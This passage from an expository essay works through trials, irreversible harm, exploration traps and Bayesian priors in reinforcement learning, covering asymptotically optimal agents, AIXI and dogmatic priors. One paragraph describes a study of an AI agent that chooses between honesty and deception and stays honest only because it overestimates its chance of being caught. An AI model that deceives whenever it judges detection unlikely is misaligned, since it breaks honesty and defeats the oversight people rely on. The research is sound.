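If clearing also produces news, V(c) is a curve, and its highest point can lie between clearing nothing and clearing the whole valley. The news is useful only for land that is still forest, so a government that clears the whole valley has the best chance of learning the truth but no decision left to use it on. The government would gain the most from the news if it kept all the forest, but it would then have the lowest chance of getting it.

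Attanasi and Montesano define the testing value as the expected value of the best choice when information can come from either a trial or waiting, minus the expected value of the best choice when it can come only from waiting. The table gives some results for the valley. In each row λ is 1 − q, so clearing the whole valley would make the news certain to arrive.

| Chance of news from waiting alone (q) | Best share to keep if clearing reveals nothing | Best share to keep if clearing can reveal the truth | Testing value |
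|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 67% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the chance to learn from clearing saves some of the forest. The government would otherwise have cleared everything, because news from waiting alone is too unlikely to justify giving up a decade of crops. When clearing part of the valley also makes news more likely, keeping the rest until the news comes becomes worthwhile. At q = 0.7, the chance to learn reduces preservation. The government would otherwise have kept the whole forest, but now clears a third of it to improve its chance of learning the truth. Attanasi and Montesano conclude that testing tends to increase preservation where preserving is expensive in the short run, because the government would otherwise clear everything in those cases.

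The top row shows how much Freeman's result depends on his assumption. As in Freeman's model, the government can learn only by clearing, but here the probability of learning is proportional to the area cleared. The government should then clear 80% of the valley, whereas under Freeman's assumption it would clear only a sliver.

Attanasi and Montesano also state that the testing value rises with q wherever it is positive. Their formulas don't support this when the alternative to testing is waiting. With λ at 0.3, for example, raising q from 0.65 to 0.7 lowers the testing value in the valley from 0.26 to 0.17, because a government that will probably get the news anyway has less reason to sacrifice trees for it.

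### How harm and information change with scale

In all these models of land, the loss from a trial is proportional to its size, so the case for a small trial depends on how fast the information shrinks as the trial gets smaller. For a possible catastrophe, it depends just as much on how fast the harm shrinks.

The village shows why. Suppose that the blight now permanently ruins only the soil it is planted in, instead of spreading everywhere. The village still gives the warning a 20% chance of being true, and it plants a share s of its land with the new crop. With probability r(s) the trial reveals the truth, and otherwise the village learns nothing and goes back to the old crop on whatever land is still good. As before, knowing the truth is worth 0.08, and ruining all the land would mean an expected harm of 0.18. Leaving aside the one-season delay, which costs less than 0.001, the net value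 of the trial is

0.08 r(s) − 0.18 s

The table compares three ways the information might depend on plot size, and also includes the earlier case where the blight spreads from any plot to every field.

| | Trial on 1% of the land | Trial on 10% | Planting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plot reveals the truth: r(s) = 1 | +0.078 | +0.062 | −0.10 |
| Information shrinks slowly: r(s) = √s | +0.006 | +0.007 | −0.10 |
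| Information is proportional to area: r(s) = s | −0.001 | −0.010 | −0.10 |
| Any plot reveals the truth, but the blight spreads everywhere | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A small trial helps if harm falls faster than information as the trial shrinks. Suppose a trial of scale s has expected harm proportional to sᵃ and yields information whose value is proportional to sᵇ. The ratio of information to harm is proportional to sᵇ⁻ᵃ. If a is larger than b, this ratio grows without limit as the trial shrinks, so some trial is small enough to be worth running, however bad the full-scale disaster would be. If a equals b, the ratio is the same at every scale, so a village that should refuse to plant everything should refuse to plant a corner too. If a is smaller than b, shrinking the trial lowers the ratio.

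Trials in business often meet the condition. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. The pilot has a limited cost and gives the firm knowledge about its own organisation that it wouldn't get by waiting. The paper also cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warn that a series of decisions is an option only if, among other things, the possible loss is bounded, which would rule out a trial plot that could infect every field.

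### Dangers that appear only at full scale

A trial can also be too small to set off the danger it is supposed to test for. Suppose the fungus that causes the blight can establish itself only if the new crop covers more than 40% of the village's land, and that it then spreads to every field. A trial on 10% of the land does no harm even if the seed carries the fungus. But the plants grow equally well with or without the fungus, so a good harvest is no evidence about the warning, and the village should still give it a 20% chance of being true. A trial on 50% of the land would show whether the warning is true, but its net value is −0.10, the same as planting the new crop on all of it.

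No trial of any size is worth running for its information in this case. A trial below the threshold does no harm but also provides no information. The main risk of the small trial is that the villagers take the healthy plot as proof that the warning was false and plant all their land, which is as risky as switching without a trial. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth may pose a similar problem, if a release small enough to be harmless is also too small to show how a full programme would affect rainfall.

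In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both by developing it further, which is risky because the step is irreversible, and by waiting, which has a drawback because people are impatient. The paper favours limits on the pace of development that adapt as learning proceeds. It judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm so far is good evidence about later systems if harm grows gradually with their power, but much weaker evidence about a danger that appears only above some threshold, because systems below the threshold would have seemed safe either way.

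If nobody knows where the threshold is, a run of safe steps is some evidence against the warning. Suppose that, if the warning is true, the village's threshold is equally likely to be any share of the land from none to all. If the villagers expand the new crop a little at a time and reach half their land without blight, the probability that the warning is true falls from 20% to about 11%.

But they had to accept a 10% risk of ruin to get that evidence. If they plan to stop at a share s, they have a 1 − 0.2s chance of getting there safely, and the land is then worth 0.9 + 0.1s. Ignoring the time the expansion takes, the plan's expected value is

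(1 − 0.2s)(0.9 + 0.1s) = 0.9 − 0.08s − 0.02s²

This is 0.855 for half the land, and it falls as s increases, so the villagers shouldn't take even the first step. Smaller steps don't help without an early sign of disaster, because the villagers learn they have crossed the threshold only when they lose the soil.

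## Why does an agent that tries everything end up in a trap?

The villagers had only one suspicious seed, and they knew how the rest of their farm worked. Someone who knew almost nothing about the world would face the same problem with every act. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to behave, deals with learners like this. Many of the field's guarantees are for agents that try everything often enough to learn what is best, and those guarantees hold only if no trial is fatal.

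### A learner that never starts again

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses a general model in which an agent acts in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. The history is the record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy may pick the next action outright or give each possible action a probability. For each history and action, the environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

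This model allows for worlds in which no situation ever repeats. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an environment where the agent gets a reward of 1 if it correctly labels the current step number "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise. The environment also doesn't have to restart. The agent has one history, which only gets longer, whereas a video game player who dies can begin the level again.

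The value of a policy is the normalised lifetime value used for the village, calculated from the present step onwards:

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … given h]

Here h is the history up to step t, r is the reward at each step, γ is that step's discount weight, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. V*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from h, which an agent could be sure of getting only if it knew the environment.

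*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows why restarts matter with the example of a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses a point for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so a trip is worth 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on every trip that someone destroys the robot. A direct trip is worth about 89 points on average, so the direct route would be better if a free replacement arrived whenever someone destroyed the robot. With only one robot, the chance of surviving 500 direct trips is less than 1%, and the safe route has the higher expected total from about the 23rd trip onwards.

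Baumann and colleagues take such cases as a reason not to use expected reward as the goal. This example doesn't require giving up expected reward, because the robot's expected total over a long life is already higher on the safe route. The mistake is to average over single trips as if each one started afresh.

### Why most guarantees leave traps out

A trap is a state, or a set of states, that gives poor reward and that the agent can never leave. An ergodic environment has no traps, because the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally defines an environment as ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

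(Some textbooks use the word differently. Baumann and colleagues quote a definition on which any fixed way of choosing actions must lead the agent into the same set of recurring states, wherever it starts. A house with two rooms and an open door between them fails this test, because an agent that always stays put will stay in whichever room it started in. The house is still ergodic in the sense used here, because the agent could always walk through the door.)

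An algorithm called R-MAX treats any action whose effects it doesn't know well as if it brought the highest possible reward. This simple method works in an ergodic environment because the agent tries the action and either finds something good or learns that nothing is there and goes back. In an environment with a trap, the same rule leads the agent into it, because the rule values an unexplored trap as highly as any other unexplored place.

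Theorists usually measure success by regret, the total reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. A learner does well if its regret per step shrinks towards zero. Hutter proved that a single policy can achieve this in every ergodic Markov decision process, an environment in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In general, no policy can guarantee this in environments with traps. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that worst-case regret then grows in proportion to time, because an agent stuck in a trap keeps losing reward at every step. Their proof that regret per step shrinks has to assume that an agent can behave badly for a while, switch to the best policy and still recover most of the value.

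Moldovan and Abbeel complained that almost all exploration methods presume ergodicity, and that authors call this a "harmless technical assumption" when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. It fails for their robot helicopter, which can't take off again after a crash. Cohen and colleagues note that algorithms that make another common simplification, that noise follows a bell curve, often do only slightly worse on real noise, whereas an algorithm that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a real environment because it was designed to disregard catastrophes.

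### Two worlds that look the same

Even a cleverer algorithm couldn't do without the assumption, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, and only its first choice matters. In one world, L leads to a reward of 0 forever and R to a reward of 1 forever. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand distinguishes the two worlds. Hutter (2000) gave this example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

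Let q be the probability that the agent's policy chooses L. The agent is ruined with probability q in the world where L is the trap, and with probability 1 − q in the world where R is. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Tossing a fair coin makes both a half, and no policy can do better in both worlds. Over m steps, the expected regret is at least m/2 in one of the worlds. Learning can't lower this bound, because the agent gets its first evidence about which action is the trap only after it has chosen.

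The example rules out only a guarantee that covers both worlds, and some choices are still more reasonable than others. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that L is the trap should choose R, which she values at 0.9. Her prior lets her decide, but it doesn't guarantee her anything if R is the trap.

Plaut and colleagues group solutions to this problem by the assumptions behind them. Some theorists let the agent restart from time to time, or assume that it can reach every state from every other. Others give it someone to ask, or enough knowledge in advance to avoid the trap.

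### What a safe but poorer action changes

The village could also keep its old crop. We can represent this as a third action, S, which gives a reward of c at every step and no information about L or R. An agent that always chooses S gets c in both worlds and is never ruined. If c is more than a half, this is a better guarantee than the coin toss gives.

An agent with a prior should compare c with the probability that it would guess right. If c is 0.9, it should try L or R only if it is more than 90% sure which one is safe, the same threshold as for the village.

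The safe action, S, avoids ruin, but the agent learns nothing about L and R from it. Each time the agent chooses S, it loses 1 − c compared with an agent that knew the right choice. So even though the agent can now avoid disaster indefinitely, it's still impossible to guarantee that its regret per step will fall to zero in both worlds.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar result for an agent that meets a new case in each round. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a course of action that it knows works well in familiar cases. Committing can never gain more than 1, but it can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as cases get less familiar. Suppose there are 100 rounds and every case is so unfamiliar that committing might lose 99. If committing would actually gain 1 each round, an agent that always abstains misses 100 points. If committing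 is harmful, doing it even once loses 99 points. Abstaining doesn't reveal which is true, so no algorithm can do well in both situations. The result depends on every case being far from anything familiar. When some cases are close to familiar ones, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm can commit there with limited risk, and its regret per round falls to zero.

### Optimal from wherever the agent stands

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter responded to the two-world example by suggesting a more lenient way of scoring. We could count a fatal first choice as one mistake, instead of counting every reward the agent loses afterward. He thought this fairer because nobody deserves much blame for a single wrong decision made with too little information.

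Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turned this idea into two exact definitions. Take a class of environments, any of which might be the real one. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history h grows

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to 0. When chance plays a part, this must happen with probability 1. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It never stops making mistakes, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. But the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to 0, so it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

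Both definitions calculate V* and V from the agent's actual history. Once the agent is in a trap where every reward is 0, the best possible policy from there and the agent's own policy both have value 0, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent do as well as is possible from its current position, even if its own recklessness put it there, whereas low regret would require it to eventually do as well as was possible from the beginning.

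Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this when they introduced the definitions, and thought it was unavoidable when learning in non-ergodic environments. Leike and colleagues wrote more bluntly that asymptotic optimality gives an agent "no incentive" to avoid traps, and that the agent even has to explore all of them in case one contains hidden treasure.

The village example shows how a guarantee of asymptotic optimality can force an agent into a trap. Suppose the village considers only two worlds possible, one in which the new crop is safe and one in which it ruins the soil forever. If the crop is safe and the village never plants it, the village keeps getting 0.9 a season when it could get 1, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. To meet either definition, it must be certain to plant eventually in the safe world. But its harvests are the same in both worlds until it plants, so it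 must also be certain to plant in the world where the crop ruins the soil, and after that it meets both definitions there too.

The same conclusion follows whether the village's prior probability that the warning is true is 1% or 99%, because asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment in the class, however improbable.

### Why the agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues extended this reasoning from one suspicious act to everything an agent could do. They considered the class of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. A theorem about agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in this class would be empty if no such agent existed. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy qualifies, even when the environments are deterministic too, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General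 Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructed an agent that qualifies by using randomness. The construction works for agents that don't become ever more far-sighted. Randomness helps because an agent can let its chance of exploring shrink to zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t will explore about 14 times in its first million steps and never stop exploring.

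The theorem also needs an assumption about the real environment, which the 2020 paper calls No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent can't get near-perfect rewards forever. It may still get a reward of 1 occasionally, or even infinitely often. An agent that had found a way to get perfect rewards forever would have no reason to look for anything better and could stop exploring.

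The Try Everything Lemma follows from this assumption. It applies to any kind of situation that a program could recognise from the history and that keeps recurring forever. For any computable policy and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for that many steps from that kind of situation infinitely many times.

Suppose the agent keeps finding itself in front of a certain lever. It pulls the lever four times, nothing much happens, and it never pulls it again. Now consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent pulls the lever a fifth time, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could calculate this environment's probabilities too, so it belongs to the class, and the agent has to do well in it. Since the agent never makes the fifth pull, it would have the same experiences there as in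 the real environment and act the same way. But every time it stood in front of the lever, the best policy would be worth 1, while its own would be worth less by a margin that never disappears, so the agent wouldn't be strongly asymptotically optimal. It must therefore pull the lever a fifth time and, by the same argument, a sixth, and so on without end.

The proof covers longer plans by adding one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, then each time the tenth step might lead to permanent perfect reward, so the agent can't pass up that step for ever either.

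### Destroyed or incapacitated

The main theorem follows in a few lines. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could bring the event about. More exactly, there must be a computable policy, a number of steps k and a fixed probability ε above zero, such that following the policy for k steps from that situation causes the event with a probability of more than ε. By the lemma, the agent will follow this policy infinitely many times. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most

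(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1%, this is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

This result applies to any event, and Cohen and colleagues use it to study the agent's own destruction. Either the agent gets destroyed, or at some point it loses any lasting ability to get itself destroyed, which they call being incapacitated. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the proof works for whatever set of histories the reader would count as destruction. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which the event may stay possible, but no situation that offers a fixed chance of causing it can keep taking up a positive share of the agent's time.

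They also ran a simulation on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and about a fifth were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Three of the agents were designed to be asymptotically optimal, including one that used a method called Thompson sampling. Averaged over 20 runs, all three did worse than an agent that left exploring to a mentor who knew where the traps were. The three kept exploring until they fell into a trap. The simulated agents only roughly approximated the ideal ones, planning just six steps ahead, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence for it.

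Agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps in environments that have them. The theorem shows that even asymptotic optimality, a much less demanding standard under which past mistakes don't count, requires enough exploration to lead the agent into a trap.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't specify how long an agent will survive. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and each exploration carries a 1% risk of destruction. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps, and its chance of survival doesn't fall to half until after about 10³⁰ steps. At one step a second, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. If the risk is 10% instead, the chance of survival falls to half after only about 530 steps. Anyone deciding whether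 to switch on a particular agent needs to know how often it will explore and how dangerous each exploration is, and the theorem doesn't provide either figure.

The class of environments is also extremely wide, including worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow and worlds where the millionth pull of a lever leads to paradise. In the comments on Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, and perhaps a good policy too.

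The village example supports his point, since two possible worlds were enough to force the village to plant. If the villagers consider only those two worlds, one good harvest settles the question and ends the danger. But an agent that considers the wide class of all computable environments can never settle it through uneventful trials, because there is always another environment in which the reward comes one trial later. The agent therefore has to keep repeating acts that each carry only a small risk, until one of them destroys it or the opportunity disappears.

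The word "incapacitated" is the least secure part of the result. Cohen and colleagues accept in a footnote that it would be an odd description of a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they argue that it fits an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot. A person who could find no way to harm herself would have lost many ordinary abilities. For example, psychiatric hospitals take even pens away from some patients.

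This is persuasive if the agent loses access to danger because it can no longer do much, but the formal definition of "inaccessible" also covers an agent that gets safer. A danger is accessible only if its probability is at least some fixed ε at every opportunity. Suppose an agent's first attempt at a feat has a 1% chance of killing it, and practice halves the risk each time. The total risk over infinitely many attempts is then less than 2%. Destruction by the feat counts as inaccessible because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, yet the agent can still do everything it could do before, and does it better. So the theorem proves that no danger can stay at a fixed level forever without eventually harming the agent, but not that every asymptotically optimal agent comes to a bad end.

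As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. By the standard of asymptotic optimality, he was wrong not to jump, because he would have flown in some computable world. An expected-utility maximiser wouldn't jump either, since it can give that world a tiny probability and weigh it against the much more probable fall. Cohen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk and stop, which they call reasonable in view of their theorem.

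## Why might a Bayesian agent never test a warning?

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and tests an action only if some plan that includes the test has the highest expected reward. It can therefore avoid the endless exploration that eventually destroys or incapacitates an asymptotically optimal agent. But it may also stop exploring while it is still wrong about the world, and may then stay wrong forever.

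### How the agent weighs a test

Let w(ν | h) be the probability that the agent gives to environment ν after history h, and let V(π, h, ν) be the value of following policy π from then on if ν is the real environment. The agent values the policy at the average over all the environments it considers,

V(π, h) = Σ w(ν | h) V(π, h, ν)

and follows whichever policy has the highest average. Theorists call the weighted collection of environments a mixture.

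The value of a policy that begins with a test already includes the gain from acting on the result and any harm the test does, so the agent needs no extra reward for curiosity.

The village with the suspicious seed is an agent of this kind, with a mixture of only two environments. At a 20% probability that the warning is true, it plants the old crop and gets the usual harvest, which was equally likely under both hypotheses. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that the warning is true by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here that ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 20%. Because the stakes are also unchanged, the village makes the same choice every season, and the probability is still 20% after a thousand harvests.

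The best-known Bayesian agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. Its mixture contains every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a short program can describe. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists hoped that it would learn to act well in any environment. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found the result somewhat surprising because people usually assume that Bayesian agents strike a principled balance between exploring and using what they already know.

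### A harmless test that the agent gives up

Cohen and colleagues give a small example that shows how an agent comes to stop. Suppose the agent chooses between two levers at each step. The old lever always pays 1/2. The new lever pays 0 until some unknown step, and from then on it pays 1 every time. It may also never start paying, and the agent gives this a probability of 1/2. It divides the other half among the possible starting steps, counting from step 0. The probability that the lever starts paying at step i is

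1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2))

This is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present step always has 10% of the remaining weight.

An agent that only ever pulls the old lever has a lifetime value of 0.5. Compare this with a plan to try the new lever once, at step 0, and keep pulling it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it does, and the agent gets 1 for ever. Otherwise the agent has lost the first step's reward and gets 1/2 from then on, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The plan is worth

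¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.45 = 0.5875

This beats 0.5, so a Bayesian agent won't ignore the new lever altogether.

Now suppose the agent tries the new lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The starting steps after 100 had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never". The agent's probability that the new lever will never pay is therefore 102/103, or about 99%. Cohen and colleagues then work out the most that another test could be worth. They generously assume that if the lever is ever going to pay, it will be paying by the time of the test, and that the agent then gets a reward of 1 for ever:

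102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to the old lever. The old lever pays 1/2 whatever is true of the new one, so pulling it provides no evidence about the new one. However long the agent waits, its probability that the new lever has started paying never rises above 1/103, and another test never becomes worthwhile.

The agent gives up much sooner than step 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, a test can be worthwhile only if the probability that the new lever will ever pay is above 1/11. A failed test at step n reduces that probability to 1/(n + 3), so any failed test after step 8 ends the agent's exploration for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, this happens after any failed test past step 98, and with 0.999, past step 998. A more patient agent can explore for longer, but for any fixed discount factor, a single failure will end exploration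 if it comes late enough.

If the new lever starts giving rewards at step 1,000, this agent will get half of what it could have had at every step from then on. Yet this example has no trap. The agent could try the new lever at any time, and if the attempt failed, it would lose one reward of 1/2, which is 0.05 of its remaining lifetime value. The agent stops trying the lever because a small, almost certain loss outweighs a large, very improbable gain.

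### Orseau's proof

Orseau's result covers every prior that gives some probability to each computable environment, so the levers example doesn't depend on a convenient choice of prior. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a short version of the proof.

In one example, an agent at a crossroads gets a reward of 1/2 for each step it stays there. Exploring takes it on a detour with no reward, after which it returns to the crossroads. Detours that begin later last longer. A detour that begins at step t lasts until the steps after it carry at most 1/t of the discount weight that remained at step t. With a discount factor of 0.9, a detour that begins at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps.

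Suppose a Bayesian agent in this environment kept exploring forever. Each time it began a detour, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. Bayesian agents learn to predict the value of the policy they are following, so the agent's estimate at those moments would also shrink towards zero.

But the agent also gives some prior probability, w, to the real environment. That environment is deterministic and always matches what the agent sees, so the agent's probability for it never falls below w. In that environment the agent could stay at the crossroads and get 1/2 forever, so it always values its best plan at w/2 or more. This value therefore can't shrink towards zero, which means the agent must take its last detour at some point.

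A second environment is identical up to that point, but exploring there leads to a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it stays at the crossroads in this one too. From then on it gets 1/2 when it could get 1. The gap never closes, so the agent is neither strongly nor weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau called this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually settles for its current strategy as good enough.

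### A prior that punishes every departure

In these examples the agent may at least explore for a while. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some priors stop a Bayesian agent from ever taking an exploratory action. One of these, the dogmatic prior, gives high probability to zero reward forever after any departure from one chosen policy.

The policy, π, can be anything that a computer program could follow, however foolish. Let M be an ordinary mixture that gives some probability to every computable environment, and let ε be any small positive number. According to the theorem, there is another mixture, M′, that also gives some probability to every computable environment. Under M′, the next action that π prescribes is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and M values continuing with π at more than ε.

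The proof constructs M′ explicitly. First define a hypothesis D that copies M for as long as the agent follows π. It gives every observation and every reward the same probability that M does. If the agent ever takes an action that π would not have taken, D predicts a reward of 0 at that step and at every later step. Then let

M′ = ½ D + (ε/2) M

The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio of 1 to ε matters.

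Next, work out how probable D is after the agent has followed π for some time. By Bayes's rule, its probability is

½ D(h) / (½ D(h) + (ε/2) M(h))

where D(h) and M(h) are the probabilities that D and M gave to everything the agent has observed. D is a perfect copy of M along π, so D(h) and M(h) are equal and cancel. What remains is 1/(1 + ε), whatever the agent has seen. The probability of M is ε/(1 + ε), and it doesn't change either.

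Now compare the agent's options. If it keeps to π, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so it values this at whatever M does, which by assumption is more than ε. If it departs from π, it expects nothing with probability 1/(1 + ε). With probability ε/(1 + ε) it faces the ordinary mixture, where no policy can be worth more than 1. So the value of departing is at most

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

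This is less than ε, so the agent stays with π, and the proof is complete.

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. The agent is about 91% sure that any departure means permanent zero reward, and it values departing at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose π pays 0.15 at every step, and the agent expects that to continue. Every other action might really pay 1, but the agent will never try one. Smaller values of ε make the prior stricter:

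| ε | Probability of permanent zero reward after a departure | Most that departing can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |

The agent stops following π only when it expects so little reward from π that it has almost nothing to lose. Someone who wanted to make it stop might therefore try punishing it for following π. In the comments on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum post about the theorem, one reader pointed out that this may be hopeless if the threshold ε is very small, because an occasional accidental reward could keep the agent's expectations above it.

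The thesis extends the proof to sets of hypotheses that don't include the mixture M by giving each environment a punishing twin. Little in the argument is specific to AIXI, and Leike and Hutter note that it applies to Bayesian agents generally if any prior is allowed.

One notable exception is an agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, where it can undo every mistake, and that becomes ever more far-sighted as it ages. This agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The thesis adds that far-sightedness is essential, because with a bounded horizon a prior can lock the agent in even though no trap exists. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps have 99% of the weight, so a threat of 44 steps without reward deters the agent almost as well as a threat of permanent ruin. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, any punishment of fixed length eventually becomes short by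 comparison, and the agent will risk it, just as a very patient village would risk one lost harvest. But an agent can rely on this exception only if it is certain from the start that there are no traps.

### Why good experience doesn't help

An agent could observe its world for a million steps without correcting such an extreme belief. This may seem strange, because it is broadly true that the starting opinions of a Bayesian who only watches matter less as evidence comes in. The standard mathematical method for predicting a sequence from all computable hypotheses also has a prior that depends on a choice of programming language. But Leike and Hutter note that, for any computable sequence without randomness, a different language changes the bound on the method's total number of errors only by a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, so it soon finds out when a forecast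 was wrong.

No such theorem holds for an agent that has to act, because its actions determine which facts it sees. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but in general it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. The dogmatic prior depends on this gap, since D and M differ only in what happens after the agent departs from that policy. Leike and Hutter write that the prior's bias is "retained indefinitely".

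The same pattern appears in a much simpler model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) considers an AI agent that can behave honestly or deceptively and is unsure how likely it is to get caught if it deceives. If it sometimes deceives, its belief settles on the true frequency, or on the nearest value it considers possible. If it never deceives, its experience fits every value it initially considered possible equally well. An agent that overestimates the risk of getting caught may therefore stay honest forever because of that mistake. People who rely on the agent would have no reason to wish it had tested the warning.

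An agent can learn about untried actions if the evidence comes from elsewhere. According to a theorem in the thesis, if another policy generates the history and explores enough, a Bayesian agent that learns from the history becomes optimal along it. So the agent fails to learn because it collects only the evidence that its prior makes worth collecting, not because it updates its beliefs incorrectly.

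### Prudence or malfunction?

Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring, and the child who never jumped to find out whether he could fly shows why. Many years of staying on the ground would not have changed his estimate of what would happen if he jumped, and he had no need to change it. (Evidence from other falling objects would have told him plenty, and it would have favoured staying where he was.)

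Leike and Hutter call what looks like the same behaviour a "serious malfunction" when a bad prior causes it, because the agent's caution may have nothing to do with real danger. They can choose any computable policy and, by making ε small enough, bring the agent's value as close as they like to that policy's value in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, a suitable prior makes it follow the policy exactly until the end.

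One example is an agent that earns 1 for each correct guess about the next binary digit in a sequence and 0 for each wrong guess. Suppose the chosen policy gets every third digit right and the others wrong. An agent with the matching dogmatic prior believes that any attempt to improve would ruin it, so it sticks to this policy and averages 1/3 per guess, while someone who tossed a coin would average about 1/2. A wrong guess has no lasting effects, so the agent isn't avoiding any real danger.

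The theorem also undermined a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. But if AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the measure uses an ordinary one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure itself uses a suitable dogmatic prior, a policy of doing nothing can score very close to the maximum.

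This result can occur even when the programming language isn't obviously crippled. The weight that AIXI gives an environment depends on the length of the shortest program for it, so the choice of language fixes the prior. The language behind the dogmatic prior can express any program from a normal language with only a few extra bits, unless ε is extremely small. Leike and Hutter say that theorists should count such languages as unnatural, but they had no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

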